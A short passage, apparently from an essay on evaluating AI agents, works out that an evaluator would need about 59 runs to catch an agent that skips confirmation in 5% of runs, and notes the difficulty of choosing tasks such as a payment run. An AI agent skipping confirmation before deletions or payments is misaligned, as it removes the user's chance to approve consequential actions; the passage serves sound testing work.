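Rare failures would take many runs to find. If a note leads the agent to skip confirmation in 5% of runs, roughly Fable 5's rate, she would need to run the task 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since $0.95^{59}\approx 0.05$. She would also have to think of the right tasks, and the note's wording would only partly help her do that. For example, a note about deleting benchmark results would give her no reason to test a month-end payment run.
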